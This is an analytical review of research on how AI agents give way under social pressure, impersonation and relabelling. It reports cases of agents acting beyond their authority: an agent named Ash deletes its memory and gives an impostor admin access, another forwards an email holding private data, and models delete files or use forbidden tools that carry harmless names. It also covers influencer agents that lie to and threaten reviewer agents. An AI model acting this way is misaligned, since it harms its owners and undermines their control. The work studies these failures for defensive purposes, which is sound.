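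A reported failure rate can also combine several attempts. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested whether models keep to an organisation's own rules of conduct. GPT-4o seriously broke them in 0.2% of cases in a single turn, 0.1% in simple longer conversations and 25.1% when an automated attacker adapted its approach. But the attacker had five strategies for each rule, and the model was counted as failing if any of them worked. If the five were independent, each would have needed to work only about 5.6% of the time to produce that result. That is still a large increase, but much smaller than the 25.1% suggests.

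### Earlier concessions in the context

An agent's earlier statements can also make later failures more likely. Ash's contradictions, for example, gave Alex new grounds for accusing it. A model may also build on its own earlier mistake, even if nobody exploits it.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measured how models perform in multi-turn conversations without hostility. Fifteen models performed an average of 39% worse across six kinds of task when they received the details gradually instead of all at once. They often guessed at missing details, committed to an answer too early and then failed to recover when the real details arrived.

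*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such problems come from the earlier replies or just from the length of the conversation. GPT-5.2 answered 729 turns from 150 real chats. In 104 of its answers, an automated judge found that something from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or unsuitable code, had wrongly carried over. Huang and colleagues retested 96 of these cases with the earlier replies replaced by irrelevant text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all of them.

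The drop in repeated mistakes after removing a model's earlier replies is partly unsurprising, because a model can hardly repeat a mistake that is no longer in its context. But the drop does show that conversation length alone didn't cause these errors. Removing earlier replies also restored some of the accuracy that models lost on maths problems when the details arrived gradually.

The best evidence about agents comes from a simulated investment fund. Arike and colleagues designed it for their *Technical Report* (2025), which measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In the follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise profit while they received messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. The drift score is roughly the share of the budget in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

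GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models stayed almost perfectly on target for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after a 30-step run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal over the next ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

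Fatigue can't explain this drift, because the models had not made any of the earlier decisions. Length is also an unlikely explanation, since the same models had resisted pressure over a run of 30 steps. The difference was that they had inherited GPT-4o-mini's record. However, they had also inherited its investments, and in a related test several models put new money into the right stocks without selling the wrong ones. Some of the measured drift may therefore be a failure to sell what the previous agent had bought. All the takeovers in this test also used the same drifting run, and a different run might have had a different effect.

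An agent's own record can have a similar effect. In another test, agents pursued profit for 15 steps before Menon and colleagues rewrote their instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched.

### Rules that lose their hold

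Early research on long prompts mostly tested whether models could find a fact placed in the middle. More recent experiments test whether models still follow a rule that appeared much earlier. Jiang and Tang found that extending travel tasks past fifty steps lowered compliance even without hostile messages, although they misleadingly describe this as simulated "fatigue".

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured compliance by turn number. Each model investigated a software fault and, in the second turn, read a file with eight formatting rules. Later messages politely asked it to continue, and the last one asked for a detailed report. The table shows how often the models obeyed a ban on bullet points in that report, with 30 runs in almost every cell.

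| Turn of the report | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Two of the models got steadily worse over a long conversation without any pressure, but Gemma never broke the rule, so this decline is common but not inevitable.

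Gamage concludes that models gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements. Mistral, for example, included a required incident number in every report. But the evidence for this is weak. Most prohibitions other than the ban on bullet points held up well, except the ban on code blocks for Mistral. Qwen often left out a required closing tag. Models may just be especially prone to using bullet points in long technical reports. The rules also came from a file that the model read during the task, so models might follow an owner's standing instructions for longer, and Gamage did not test rules about serious matters such as passwords.

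Length may not have caused the decline. In Gamage's statistical analysis, the amount of text predicted failures, and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. But when two other models received neutral padding instead of descriptions of extra tools, the padding produced only 38% of the tools' effect in one model and none in the other, so the content of the extra text evidently matters. Gamage also points out that if a model uses bullet points at turn 10, they are still in its context at turn 16. Some of the apparent fading may therefore come from the model copying its own earlier violations.

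A model can also break a rule it remembers. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tracked two models over five turns of developing ideas under pressure. The share of runs in which Gemini Flash-Lite broke its constraints rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second, then only to 86.8% by the fifth. It could still state the constraints after every turn. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%. Gemini Flash-Lite's sudden jump and plateau does not resemble gradual exhaustion or gradual forgetting.

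In very long tasks, an agent may lose a rule altogether. Many agents replace their history with a summary when it no longer fits into the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) found across seven model families that these summaries can leave out a rule, after which the agent does something it had reliably refused to do. Making the model firmer would not prevent this, because the rule is missing from its record.

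### Telling the three apart

A long, hostile conversation usually combines all three effects. In *PropensityBench*, for example, each new message gave the agent another chance to fail, added to the record of failed attempts and moved the agent further from its original instructions. Three fairly simple experiments could separate these effects. The table applies them to the tenant's fifty requests and shows the result to expect if only one explanation is true.

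| Experiment | Repeated chances | Earlier concessions | Fading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make each request in a fresh session | As many agents fail at least once as in one long conversation | Fewer fail | Fewer fail |
| Reset the context just before the last request | The last request works as often as without the reset | It works less often | It works less often |
| Replace the first 49 requests with friendly, unrelated work of the same length | The last request works no more often than a first one | It works no more often than a first one | It works more often than a first one |

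The resets have to clear the agent's notes as well as the conversation. The friendly work also mustn't tempt the agent to break the rule, or its own violations would accumulate, as they may have done in Gamage's experiment. It would also be useful to keep all the tenant's messages but replace the agent's earlier replies with firm refusals of the same length. If that prevented the failure, the cause would be the agent's earlier replies rather than the tenant's persistence or the length of the conversation.

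### Why "exhaustion" should be three categories

Exhaustion is a useful category for people because it names a condition of the target that rest can relieve. For agents, it would group problems that need different and sometimes conflicting remedies. A fresh session removes earlier concessions, but it also gives the tenant another independent try. A summary can remove old contradictions, but it may also remove the rule about the ledger. Repeating the rule may stop it from fading, but won't necessarily help against someone who can keep trying until an unlikely failure happens.

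A taxonomy for agents should therefore replace exhaustion with *repeated attempts*, *accumulated concessions* and *distance from the rule*. For repeated attempts, a coder would record how many requests someone made and whether those requests shared a context. For accumulated concessions, the coder would record what the agent had already conceded or got wrong, and for distance from the rule, how much text had appeared since the rule and whether the rule was still in the context. A researcher can check all of this in the agent's logs without judging whether the agent seemed tired.

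## Impersonation and relabelling: failures the three taxonomies do not name

An agent can also fail at the first request, even a polite one. Suppose a stranger writes to the letting company's agent under the manager's name and asks it to "archive" the deposits ledger with a tool that deletes files, and the agent does so, destroying the ledger. The message contains no threat, blame or deadline, so a coder working from a bullying questionnaire, Biderman's list or a scheme of interrogation techniques would find almost nothing to record.

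### Agents that serve whoever asks

Natalie, the researcher who asked Ash to keep a secret in *Agents of Chaos*, also wrote to Andy's two agents, Doug and Mira. Without involving Andy, she asked them to run commands, list and move files, and show her the contents of some. Shapira and colleagues report that the agents did most of this. They generally complied unless a request looked harmful, even if it had no clear purpose and did nothing for Andy. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away Andy's private email address in the process.

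Ordinary favours for Natalie were arguably part of the agents' job rather than failures, because Shapira and colleagues write on the project's website that the agents had a mandate to help any researcher who asked. But some of the help harmed Andy. At Natalie's request, both agents kept a growing file on their conversations with her. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the email server stopped working. The agents had not warned Andy about the growing load.

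Doug and Mira ran on the same model, but when Natalie asked each of them to move a file, Mira did it and Doug refused. Doug later warned Mira that Natalie was making the same requests to both of them. Mira replied that it had trusted the research context more and would stop. Neither the model nor the type of request explains their different responses, which may have come from their earlier conversations or from chance.

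Newer models also take instructions from people they don't work for. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured how often agents acted on an instruction they had read from someone other than the user. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 56.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 29.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 72.7%. Asking for confirmation would have been the most sensible response, but the agents had orders never to ask anyone for it. They could still have finished the user's task as written, or stopped and explained why.

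### The owner's name in two channels

In another case, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then took Chris's display name and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was still the researcher's, and refused again.

The same false name worked in a new private channel. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, and it inferred from the name and tone that it was talking to Chris. It went along with a shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its name and gave the impostor administrative access.

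Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before this attempt succeeded, so the case doesn't show how often impersonation works. In the new channel, Ash lost both its record of the account and its reasons for suspicion, so the case also doesn't show which loss let this attempt succeed. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's permanent instructions. This should help on the same platform, but not when a message arrives by another route.

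Ash did not believe every claim of authority. Another researcher sent it more than a dozen messages with fake system commands and administrator tags, and Ash answered that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". But the researcher was asking for obviously harmful things, such as instructions for starting someone else's car without a key, so Ash may have refused because the requests were harmful rather than because the tags were fake.

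A model that accepts a false identity also doesn't always go on to do something forbidden. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a model that correctly said it couldn't verify a user's claim to be its developer. Later in the conversation, the model treated the claim as established without any proof, but it still refused to hand over passwords and internal network addresses.

### The forwarded emails

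The agent Jarvis managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, Danny, where the researchers had planted emails containing a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. When a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, Jarvis refused, but when he asked for the full email instead, Jarvis sent it with nothing removed.

On their website, Shapira and colleagues describe this as a difference between two verbs, since Jarvis would not "share" the data but would "forward" it. In the paper, the requests differ in more than the verb, because one names the sensitive item and the other names an email that contains it. Jarvis apparently recognised a request for a secret but did not check whether an ordinary-looking email contained one. It later refused, despite repeated arguments, to alter the bank details in the stored emails, perhaps because tampering is easier to recognise from the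 request alone.

The researcher also applied pressure in this case by inventing a project, mentioning Danny by name and saying that a deadline was close, so the rewording may not have been the only cause.

### A harmless name for a dangerous tool

*PropensityBench* tests relabelling on a larger scale. In the main runs, the forbidden tool's name made the danger plain. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the runs with milder names. For example, they replaced a name that mentioned forcing an escalation of privileges with one about enabling direct access to logs. The tool's function stayed the same, and the agent's instructions still named the tool and warned against it.

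o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of runs under its plain name and 59.3% under a harmless one. Both figures cover whole runs, including the pressing messages, so they are not failure rates without pressure. The third column of the table estimates the rate before the first message from the timing of each model's failures, and all figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | Plain name, before any message | Harmless name, before any message | Plain name, by the end | Harmless name, by the end |
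|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.8 | about 33 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | about 21 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o3 | 2.2 | about 17 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | about 19 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | about 50 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | about 6 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6 | about 32 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

On average, the harmless name added about 14 points before anyone sent a message and 17 points by the end. Most of the effect didn't depend on the messages, although the safe tool was already broken. The 17 points are nearly three times the gap between the strongest and weakest of the six dimensions of pressure. Knowing the tool's name would help more in forecasting whether o4-mini would fail than knowing the kind of pressure.

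The three models with the lowest scores under plain names (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini) had the three largest increases, so some of their apparent caution was evidently a response to the name. Sehwag and colleagues call this "shallow alignment", in which a model avoids actions that sound harmful without giving enough weight to their consequences. It is reasonable for a model to treat a tool's name as some evidence of what the tool does, but the explicit warning these models received was better evidence.

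The harmless-sounding names could be accurate. The renamed tool did give direct access to logs, so a coder who looked only for lies would miss the euphemism.

### Labels that an agent cannot or does not check

In the impersonation, the forwarded emails and the renamed tools, the agent judged a person or an action by a label, but its opportunity to check that label differed in each case. Ash had no record in the new channel of which ID belonged to Chris. Jarvis could read the email before sending it, and the models in *PropensityBench* already had the warning in their context. More information might have helped Ash, but it would do little for a model that already has the facts and still relies on the name.

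Natalie's requests fit this explanation less well because she used her own name. Mira may have relied on the label "research", but the more basic problem was that the agents did not establish whether Natalie had any authority over Andy's files.

A human employee of the letting company would have more ways to check who was asking. They might know the manager's face and voice, or ask a colleague whether the request made sense. These checks often fail too. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which social engineering was the second most common pattern, at 17%. It also describes AI voice agents that can complete identity checks at banks, so a voice is becoming weaker evidence of who is speaking. In a study cited by *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), after week-long conversations, people complied with an AI scam agent 46% of the time and with human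 operators 18% of the time.

An agent can compare a long user ID exactly, every time, if someone has given it the right one. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes attacks that combined invented authority with faked consent. The attacks got past simple rules about consent but failed when the agent had to check the sender's identity at each step.

An agent can also consult the person it works for. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 13.9% of runs in which they consulted that person and 21.7% of runs in which they didn't. Consulting may not explain the difference, since a more cautious agent may both consult more and overstep less. In the same study, agents overstepped more often under benign pressures than under malicious instructions planted in their material.

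Proof of identity can increase harm. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested ways to stop displayed identities from swaying agents running on Minimax-M3. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements. Proving that the identities were genuine increased the final harm in every software set-up tested, apparently because the agents then trusted the names more. A real manager can also make a bad request, so an agent has to check what that person is allowed to request as well as who they are.

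### What fraud research covers

Research on fraud and social engineering fits these cases better than research on abuse does. *LLM agents security duality* defines social engineering as using deception and manipulation to obtain sensitive information or unauthorised access. One standard method is the *pretext*, an invented identity or story that makes a request seem normal. Pretexts partly overlap with Yukl's legitimating tactics, which include both true and false claims of authority.

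| Case | Is there a false pretext? | Is there a legitimating tactic? |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie's requests to Doug and Mira | No, she used her own name | No |
| The forwarded emails | Yes, the invented project, but not the rewording | Perhaps, in the use of Danny's name |
| The impersonated owner | Yes | Yes, a false claim of authority |
| The renamed tool | No, nobody tells the agent a false story | No |

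The pretext category fully covers only impersonation, and it overlaps with other categories in security research. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), for example, lists impersonating an authority separately from social engineering, so two coders could easily label the same message differently.

Computer security has a closer match for Natalie's requests in the *confused deputy*, a program whose legitimate authority someone else uses for their own ends. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to agents that outsiders manipulate by planting text in the agents' material. Natalie didn't need to plant anything, but Doug and Mira likewise used Andy's permissions for someone else's purposes.

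The renamed tool doesn't fit any of these categories because they all require someone who wants something from the agent, and a programmer could give a dangerous tool a bland name by accident. Researchers coding for such failures would have to record whether an action's name matched its effect, as well as what anyone said to the agent.

### Why every category needs a neutral control

If agents often fail without pressure, a high failure rate under threats or false authority is weak evidence that the pressure caused the failures. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. Ten models each had a tool for deleting files and read one of three messages in their stored memory. The table shows how many of 150 trials led to an attempted deletion.

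| Message | Trials with a deletion |
|---|---|
| A forged notice that claimed authority and ordered the deletion | 150 for four models, 15 to 40 for four others, 0 for two Claude models |
| A casual request from a colleague, with a reason but no claim of authority | 71 to 150 for all ten models |
| A neutral maintenance note that asked for nothing | 84 for GPT-4.1 mini, 79 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0 for the other eight |

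Both Claude models deleted files when a colleague casually asked, and GPT-4.1 mini deleted them in more than half of the trials in which nobody had asked. Without these controls, the Claude models would have looked safe and GPT-4.1 mini would have looked completely obedient to false authority. Six of the ten models obeyed the casual request more often than the forged notice, so the claim of authority may have made them suspicious more than it persuaded them.

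The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the casual request gave a reason and Leong ran the controls three days later. The models' instructions also didn't forbid deletion, so granting a polite request broke no rules. The results show how readily the models acted on unverified messages, but they don't measure how often the models would break an explicit prohibition.

Tests of whether a model questions forged messages also need a control. When Leong told the models to analyse the message before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the forged notice in all 150 trials, but it also questioned the neutral note in all 150. Testing only forged notices would have made its detection look perfect.

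The right control depends on the question. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models obeyed fake user messages, and adjusted for how often they did the same task when the real user asked. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts and rules the same and changed only whether the model had tools. Some models followed the rules when they could only write text but broke them when they had tools, so even a neutral control request has to go to an agent with the same tools.

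By contrast, the simulated attackers in *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) combine impersonation with authority, urgency and emotional pressure, and change tactics when the agent refuses. This is realistic, but it means a failure can't be attributed to any one tactic. For the letting company's agent, a fair test of the tenant's threat would compare it with a calm request for the same deletion, sent from the same account, with the same tool and tool name.

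## Which categories of pressure predict failure

Many experiments on AI agents test one kind of pressure or mix several kinds, so their failure rates can't show which kind matters most. Smith and colleagues compared persuasion, deception and coercion by trying all three on the same models in the same tasks.

### Five settings

In every run, one agent (the *influencer*) wanted something from another (the *target*). In the first three settings, the target was a reviewer who could approve or reject a proposal, and every proposal had a defect that justified rejecting it.

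| Setting | What the influencer wants | Why the target should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | Approval of a new product feature | The feature breaks data-protection rules |
| Code review | Approval of a software release | The code has a fault, such as predictable login tokens |
| Methodology review | Approval of a research report | The report omits a planned analysis and denies any change of plan |
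| Scheduling | A meeting at its own user's favourite time | The target's user is busy then |
| Automated research | A change in the target's line of research | The target already has a different assignment |

In the first four settings, each of six models played the influencer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B as targets. Smith and colleagues aimed for 100 runs of every combination of models, scenario and instruction. The reviewers approved the proposal about 8% of the time when the influencer only presented it and accepted their answer.

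An influencer instructed to persuade could present the documented facts in a better light but could not invent any. One instructed to deceive could say anything. One instructed to coerce also had tools that made its threats credible. For example, it could file a report against the reviewer or a complaint that might damage a named person's career. The target received an alert after each filing, so the threats had consequences within the simulation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that few real agents would have so much authority over their reviewers.

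### Trying a tactic and being told to try it

An influencer agent does not always use the tactic it is told to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs that called for coercion. Smith and colleagues therefore report two effects. The *instruction effect* compares neutral runs with all the runs in which the influencer was told to use a tactic. The *attempt effect* includes only the runs in which it tried the tactic and kept to the other rules. The table gives both as percentage-point changes in approval, with the attempt effect first.

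| Setting | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | 14.1, 16.2 | 44.1, 36.9 | 0.5, −0.7 |
| Code review | 27.6, 27.4 | 35.4, 31.4 | 30.2, 13.9 |
| Methodology review | 7.5, 10.4 | 12.1, 13.6 | 30.6, 8.6 |
| All three | 17.7, 18.9 | 35.5, 31.2 | 15.0, 5.7 |

The instruction effect is the fairer comparison because the researchers decided which runs got which instruction. The influencers decided whether to attempt the tactic, and they may have done so mostly when it was likely to work. The filter kept 91% of neutral runs but only 58% of deception runs, 37% of persuasion runs and 20% of coercion runs. A deception run counted only if the influencer made a checkable false claim and later admitted it, so models that admit their lies are overrepresented.

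A third estimate, the *complier average causal effect*, avoids this selection. It is the effect of attempting a tactic in runs where the influencer tries it only because of the instruction. In its simplest form, it divides the rise in approvals by the rise in attempts:

$$\text{CACE} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{told}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{neutral}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{told}} - \bar{D}_{\text{neutral}}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of runs that end in approval and $\bar{D}$ is the share in which the influencer tries the tactic. Across all coercion runs, approvals rose by 5.9 points and threats by 61.6 points, which gives an estimated effect of about 9.5 points. The estimates are 20.4 points for persuasion and 41.7 points for deception. Deception ranks first and coercion last on all three measures.

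### How firm the ranking is

The instructions did not produce pure examples of each tactic. Influencers made false claims in 57% of persuasion runs, although their instructions forbade it, and in 42% of coercion runs, compared with 3.5% of neutral runs. Some of persuasion's effect could therefore be due to deception, but honest persuasion seems to have worked too. Runs with false claims produced 62% of the persuasion group's approvals, so they succeeded only about 1.2 times as often as persuasion runs without them. The attempt effect, which excludes runs with false claims, is also nearly as large as the instruction effect.

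It is unclear exactly what counts as deception. In the privacy reviews, targets gave approval in 48% of the deception runs with a false claim and 16% of those without one. In the code reviews, the rates were 48% and 44%. Many influencers in the code reviews made statements about how the company would use the software, which they could not have known. The graders did not count these statements as false because no document contradicted them, but a reviewer who accepts an invented fact that can't be checked has arguably been deceived too.

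The targets also had more chances to approve when the influencer was applying a tactic. A neutral run ended with the first decision, but the other runs continued after a rejection, up to a limit of eight messages. Some targets might have changed their minds if a polite agent had kept talking. The approval rate was 18 points higher than in comparable neutral runs even when an influencer told to deceive made no false claim, and 6 points higher when one told to coerce made no threat. If the instruction itself caused these increases, the third estimate falls to about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion.

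Extra turns can't easily explain why deception ranked first, because all three tactics involved extra turns. They also don't guarantee more approvals, since coercion had no effect in the privacy reviews despite the longer conversations. Testing a neutral agent with the same number of turns would have shown how much the extra turns matter.

The order of persuasion and coercion is less certain. In the methodology reviews, coercion had by far the largest attempt effect, at 30.6 points. This probably reflects which influencers made threats, because the third estimate for coercion in that setting is 13.6 points, compared with 19.5 for deception and 10.4 for persuasion.

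The instruction to coerce raised approvals by 13.9 points among code reviewers, whose policy stated that urgency and business pressure were irrelevant to how serious a fault was. Coercion had no effect on privacy reviewers, who were told to interpret the rules reasonably. Smith and colleagues had expected coercion to work better where reviewers could use their own judgement. The settings differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that strict rules make coercion more effective, but the code reviewers' policy didn't stop coercion from working.

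The averages also don't show the large differences between targets. The next table shows the attempt effect of deception, averaged over the influencers for which Smith and colleagues published an estimate.

| Target | Privacy review | Code review | Methodology review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3 | +41 | +3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +62 | +44 | +23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +73 | +23 | +10 |

If we knew only that an influencer was lying, we would forecast a rise of about 36 points for every model in every setting. That forecast would be badly wrong for Sonnet in two settings and for GPT-5.4 mini in the privacy reviews. Sonnet's resistance in the privacy reviews also does little to predict how it handles lies about code.

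The scheduling results depend on what counts as success. Influencers got their preferred time in 2.7% of neutral runs, 36.3% of persuasion runs, 53.5% of coercion runs and 69.7% of deception runs. But 34.9% of persuasion runs and 44.7% of coercion runs ended with no meeting, which cancelled out most of the gains in the average score.

Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of these breakdowns. With Sonnet, 62% of persuasion runs and 83% of coercion runs ended without a meeting, compared with 19% to 26% for the other two targets. Sonnet had offered a time acceptable to both users in 94% of the persuasion runs, but the influencer usually held out for its preferred time. These breakdowns are bad for both users, but they hardly show Sonnet failing to resist pressure. A configuration error also limited the coercion runs to eight messages instead of twelve, so some might otherwise have ended in a deal.

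In the automated research setting, Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion. An influencer with a secret aim posted its findings on a shared forum and tried to draw a colleague away from its assigned research. The share of targets that changed direction rose by 21.4 percentage points as a result. This shows that persuasion can work on an agent's peer as well as on a reviewer, but it doesn't help rank the categories.

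Lying, the highest-ranked category, is not always a form of pressure. An influencer can invent a deadline to make refusing seem worse, but a lie can also make a defect seem harmless, so that approving the proposal looks like the right decision. A taxonomy built around blame, threats and exhaustion would have no obvious place for this second kind of lie.

### Threats that the targets dismissed

When a target rejected a proposal after a threat, it named the coercion in 80% of cases and wrote in 77% that the coercion had no bearing on the review. In 13% of its rejections, Sonnet 4.6 also wrote that giving in would itself be a failure.

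How often an influencer made threats was a poor predictor of its success. In the three review settings, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never expressed a threat, and targets approved 18% of its proposals in the coercion runs. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of runs and also won approval 18% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and succeeded in 13% and 12%. The comparison is rough because the influencers also differed in how well they argued and how often they lied.

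No target cited a threat as a reason for approving, either. Smith and colleagues suggest two explanations. The arguments alone may have convinced the targets, since 99.7% of the 943 approvals that followed a threat came either at the target's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. Or the arguments may have given the targets a way to yield to the threat without losing face. Governments sometimes give in to a threat but present the decision as their own so that they don't appear weak.

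The simpler explanation, that arguments caused most of the effect, fits somewhat better than the face-saving one. Saving face normally requires a reputation to protect, and it is unclear what reputation these reviewers had. They also discussed the threats openly when they rejected proposals. The lack of any effect in the privacy reviews is another problem for the face-saving explanation, because influencers there threatened and argued just as they did elsewhere. Face-saving is still possible, and a target's silence about the threat does not rule it out. In Laurmaa's experiment, for example, other agents' behaviour had a strong effect that the tested agent never mentioned.

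An experiment could separate the two by sending targets the same request with a fixed argument, a fixed threat, both or neither. If $p_A$, $p_T$, $p_{AT}$ and $p_0$ are the approval rates in those four conditions, the quantity to measure is

$$I = (p_{AT} - p_A) - (p_T - p_0).$$

If only the arguments make targets yield, adding a threat to an argument should change nothing, so $p_{AT}$ should equal $p_A$. If targets want a respectable reason to yield, a threat should have more effect when an argument supplies that reason, so $I$ should be positive. If a threat works by itself, $p_T$ should be higher than $p_0$. The researchers would have to write the messages in advance, because an influencer that can improvise will almost always add arguments.

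### Emotional appeals, technical tricks and demanding patients

Data on prompts that people share online seem to give more support to psychological categories. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 prompts from public forums and code repositories, rewrote each in up to 71 ways and tested them on nine models. Emotional manipulation produced forbidden content in 4.9% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for the most successful technical disguise, 1.2% for a simple letter-substitution code and 2.0% overall.

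Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation is the dominant threat, but their figures are weaker evidence for this than the conclusion implies, because they compare only the most successful method from each category. Padding a request with harmless text, which is neither emotional nor a threat, succeeded 4.4% of the time, half a percentage point less than emotional manipulation. The choice of model made a larger difference; the overall success rate was 0.6% for GPT-4.5 and 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Only 16.9% of the rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one model family.

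The figures in *PrompTrend* are also hard to reconcile. A later analysis divides the prompts into two risk bands with success rates of 11.3% and 16.9%, both above the reported overall rate of 2.0%. The ranking may still be right, but the size of the gap between emotional and technical methods is uncertain.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between the five tactics it tested. A simulated patient asked 19 models for care that medical guidelines advised against. The patient wanted a brain scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral infection or opioids for back pain, and repeated the request over ten exchanges. Each model had 75 of these conversations.

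| Tactic | Conversations in which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| Citing supposed research | 39.3% |
| Expressing fear | 36.1% |
| Describing what other patients or doctors did | 35.8% |
| Demanding and challenging the doctor | 35.4% |
| Treating the decision as already made | 35.1% |

None of the differences between tactics was statistically significant. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model vulnerable to one tactic is generally vulnerable to all of them. But every simulated patient had instructions to reject refusals and keep escalating, and this persistence may have mattered more than the choice of tactic. The study also had no patient who asked calmly and accepted the answer, so it can't show how much any of the five tactics added.

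These five tactics also don't match the categories that Smith and colleagues used. A patient who cites nonexistent research and one who invents a previous doctor's opinion are both deceiving the doctor. Differences between honest and false claims may be lost within each row.

### Whether two coders choose the same label

Smith and colleagues knew which instruction each influencer had. But anyone sorting real conversations has to choose a category by reading the messages, so the labels are reliable only to the extent that coders agree.

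Suppose two coders judge whether each of 200 messages to the letting company's agent uses guilt. They agree that 40 do and 130 don't. They disagree on the other 30, with each coder saying yes to 15 where the other says no.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 15 |
| First coder: no | 15 | 130 |

They agree on 170 of 200 messages, or 85%. Each says yes to 55 messages (27.5%), so the agreement expected by chance is

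$$p_e = 0.275^2 + 0.725^2 \approx 0.601,$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.601}{1 - 0.601} \approx 0.62.$$

Researchers often call this substantial agreement. But when one coder finds guilt in a message, the other agrees only 73% of the time (40 of 55). Because some messages would have the wrong label, a model that gave in to every message that used guilt would look as if it resisted some of them.

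If the coders are equally accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to whether the agent fails, the correlation between one coder's label and failure is about $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times what it would be with a perfect label. A kappa of 0.62 would therefore reduce the correlation by about a fifth, and a kappa of 0.27 by almost half.

Published results suggest that agreement of 0.62 is realistic for a yes-or-no judgement. In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three students read each of 4,000 film dialogues and decided whether it contained manipulation. In *CLAIM* (2025), annotators did the same for courtroom dialogues and also identified the main manipulator. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) compared the labels that three language models gave to 10,600 messages asking for charitable donations. Smith and colleagues recruited 247 people online to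 check their automated graders, and two people read 53 of the transcripts. The table shows kappa, or a similar statistic, for these labels.

| Material | What the coders decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom dialogues | Whether there is manipulation | 0.68 |
| Courtroom dialogues | Who the main manipulator is | 0.59 |
| Film dialogues | Whether there is manipulation | 0.60 |
| Donation requests | Persuasion or managing the conversation | 0.66 to 0.75 |
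| Donation requests | Which of 41 detailed labels applies | 0.38 to 0.54 |
| Conversations between agents | Whether the influencer made a threat | 0.39 |
| Conversations between agents | Whether it went beyond a neutral presentation | 0.17 |

Agreement was lower for detailed labels than for broad ones. About 70% of the film dialogues counted as manipulative by majority vote, but only 54% received a technique label, which required two of the three students to choose the same technique. A scheme with dozens of tactics may describe pressure more precisely, but its labels will probably be less reliable.

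The low figures for conversations between agents are surprising, since a threat seems easy to recognise, but the conversations were long and technical and the annotators were not specialists. When two annotators agreed with each other, their label matched the automated grader's 91% of the time, so the grader may be more reliable than a single annotator. Smith and colleagues also read 48 of the disagreements between people and the grader. The grader was clearly wrong in only 12, and almost all the others came from unclear definitions, which better training of the annotators would not fix by itself.

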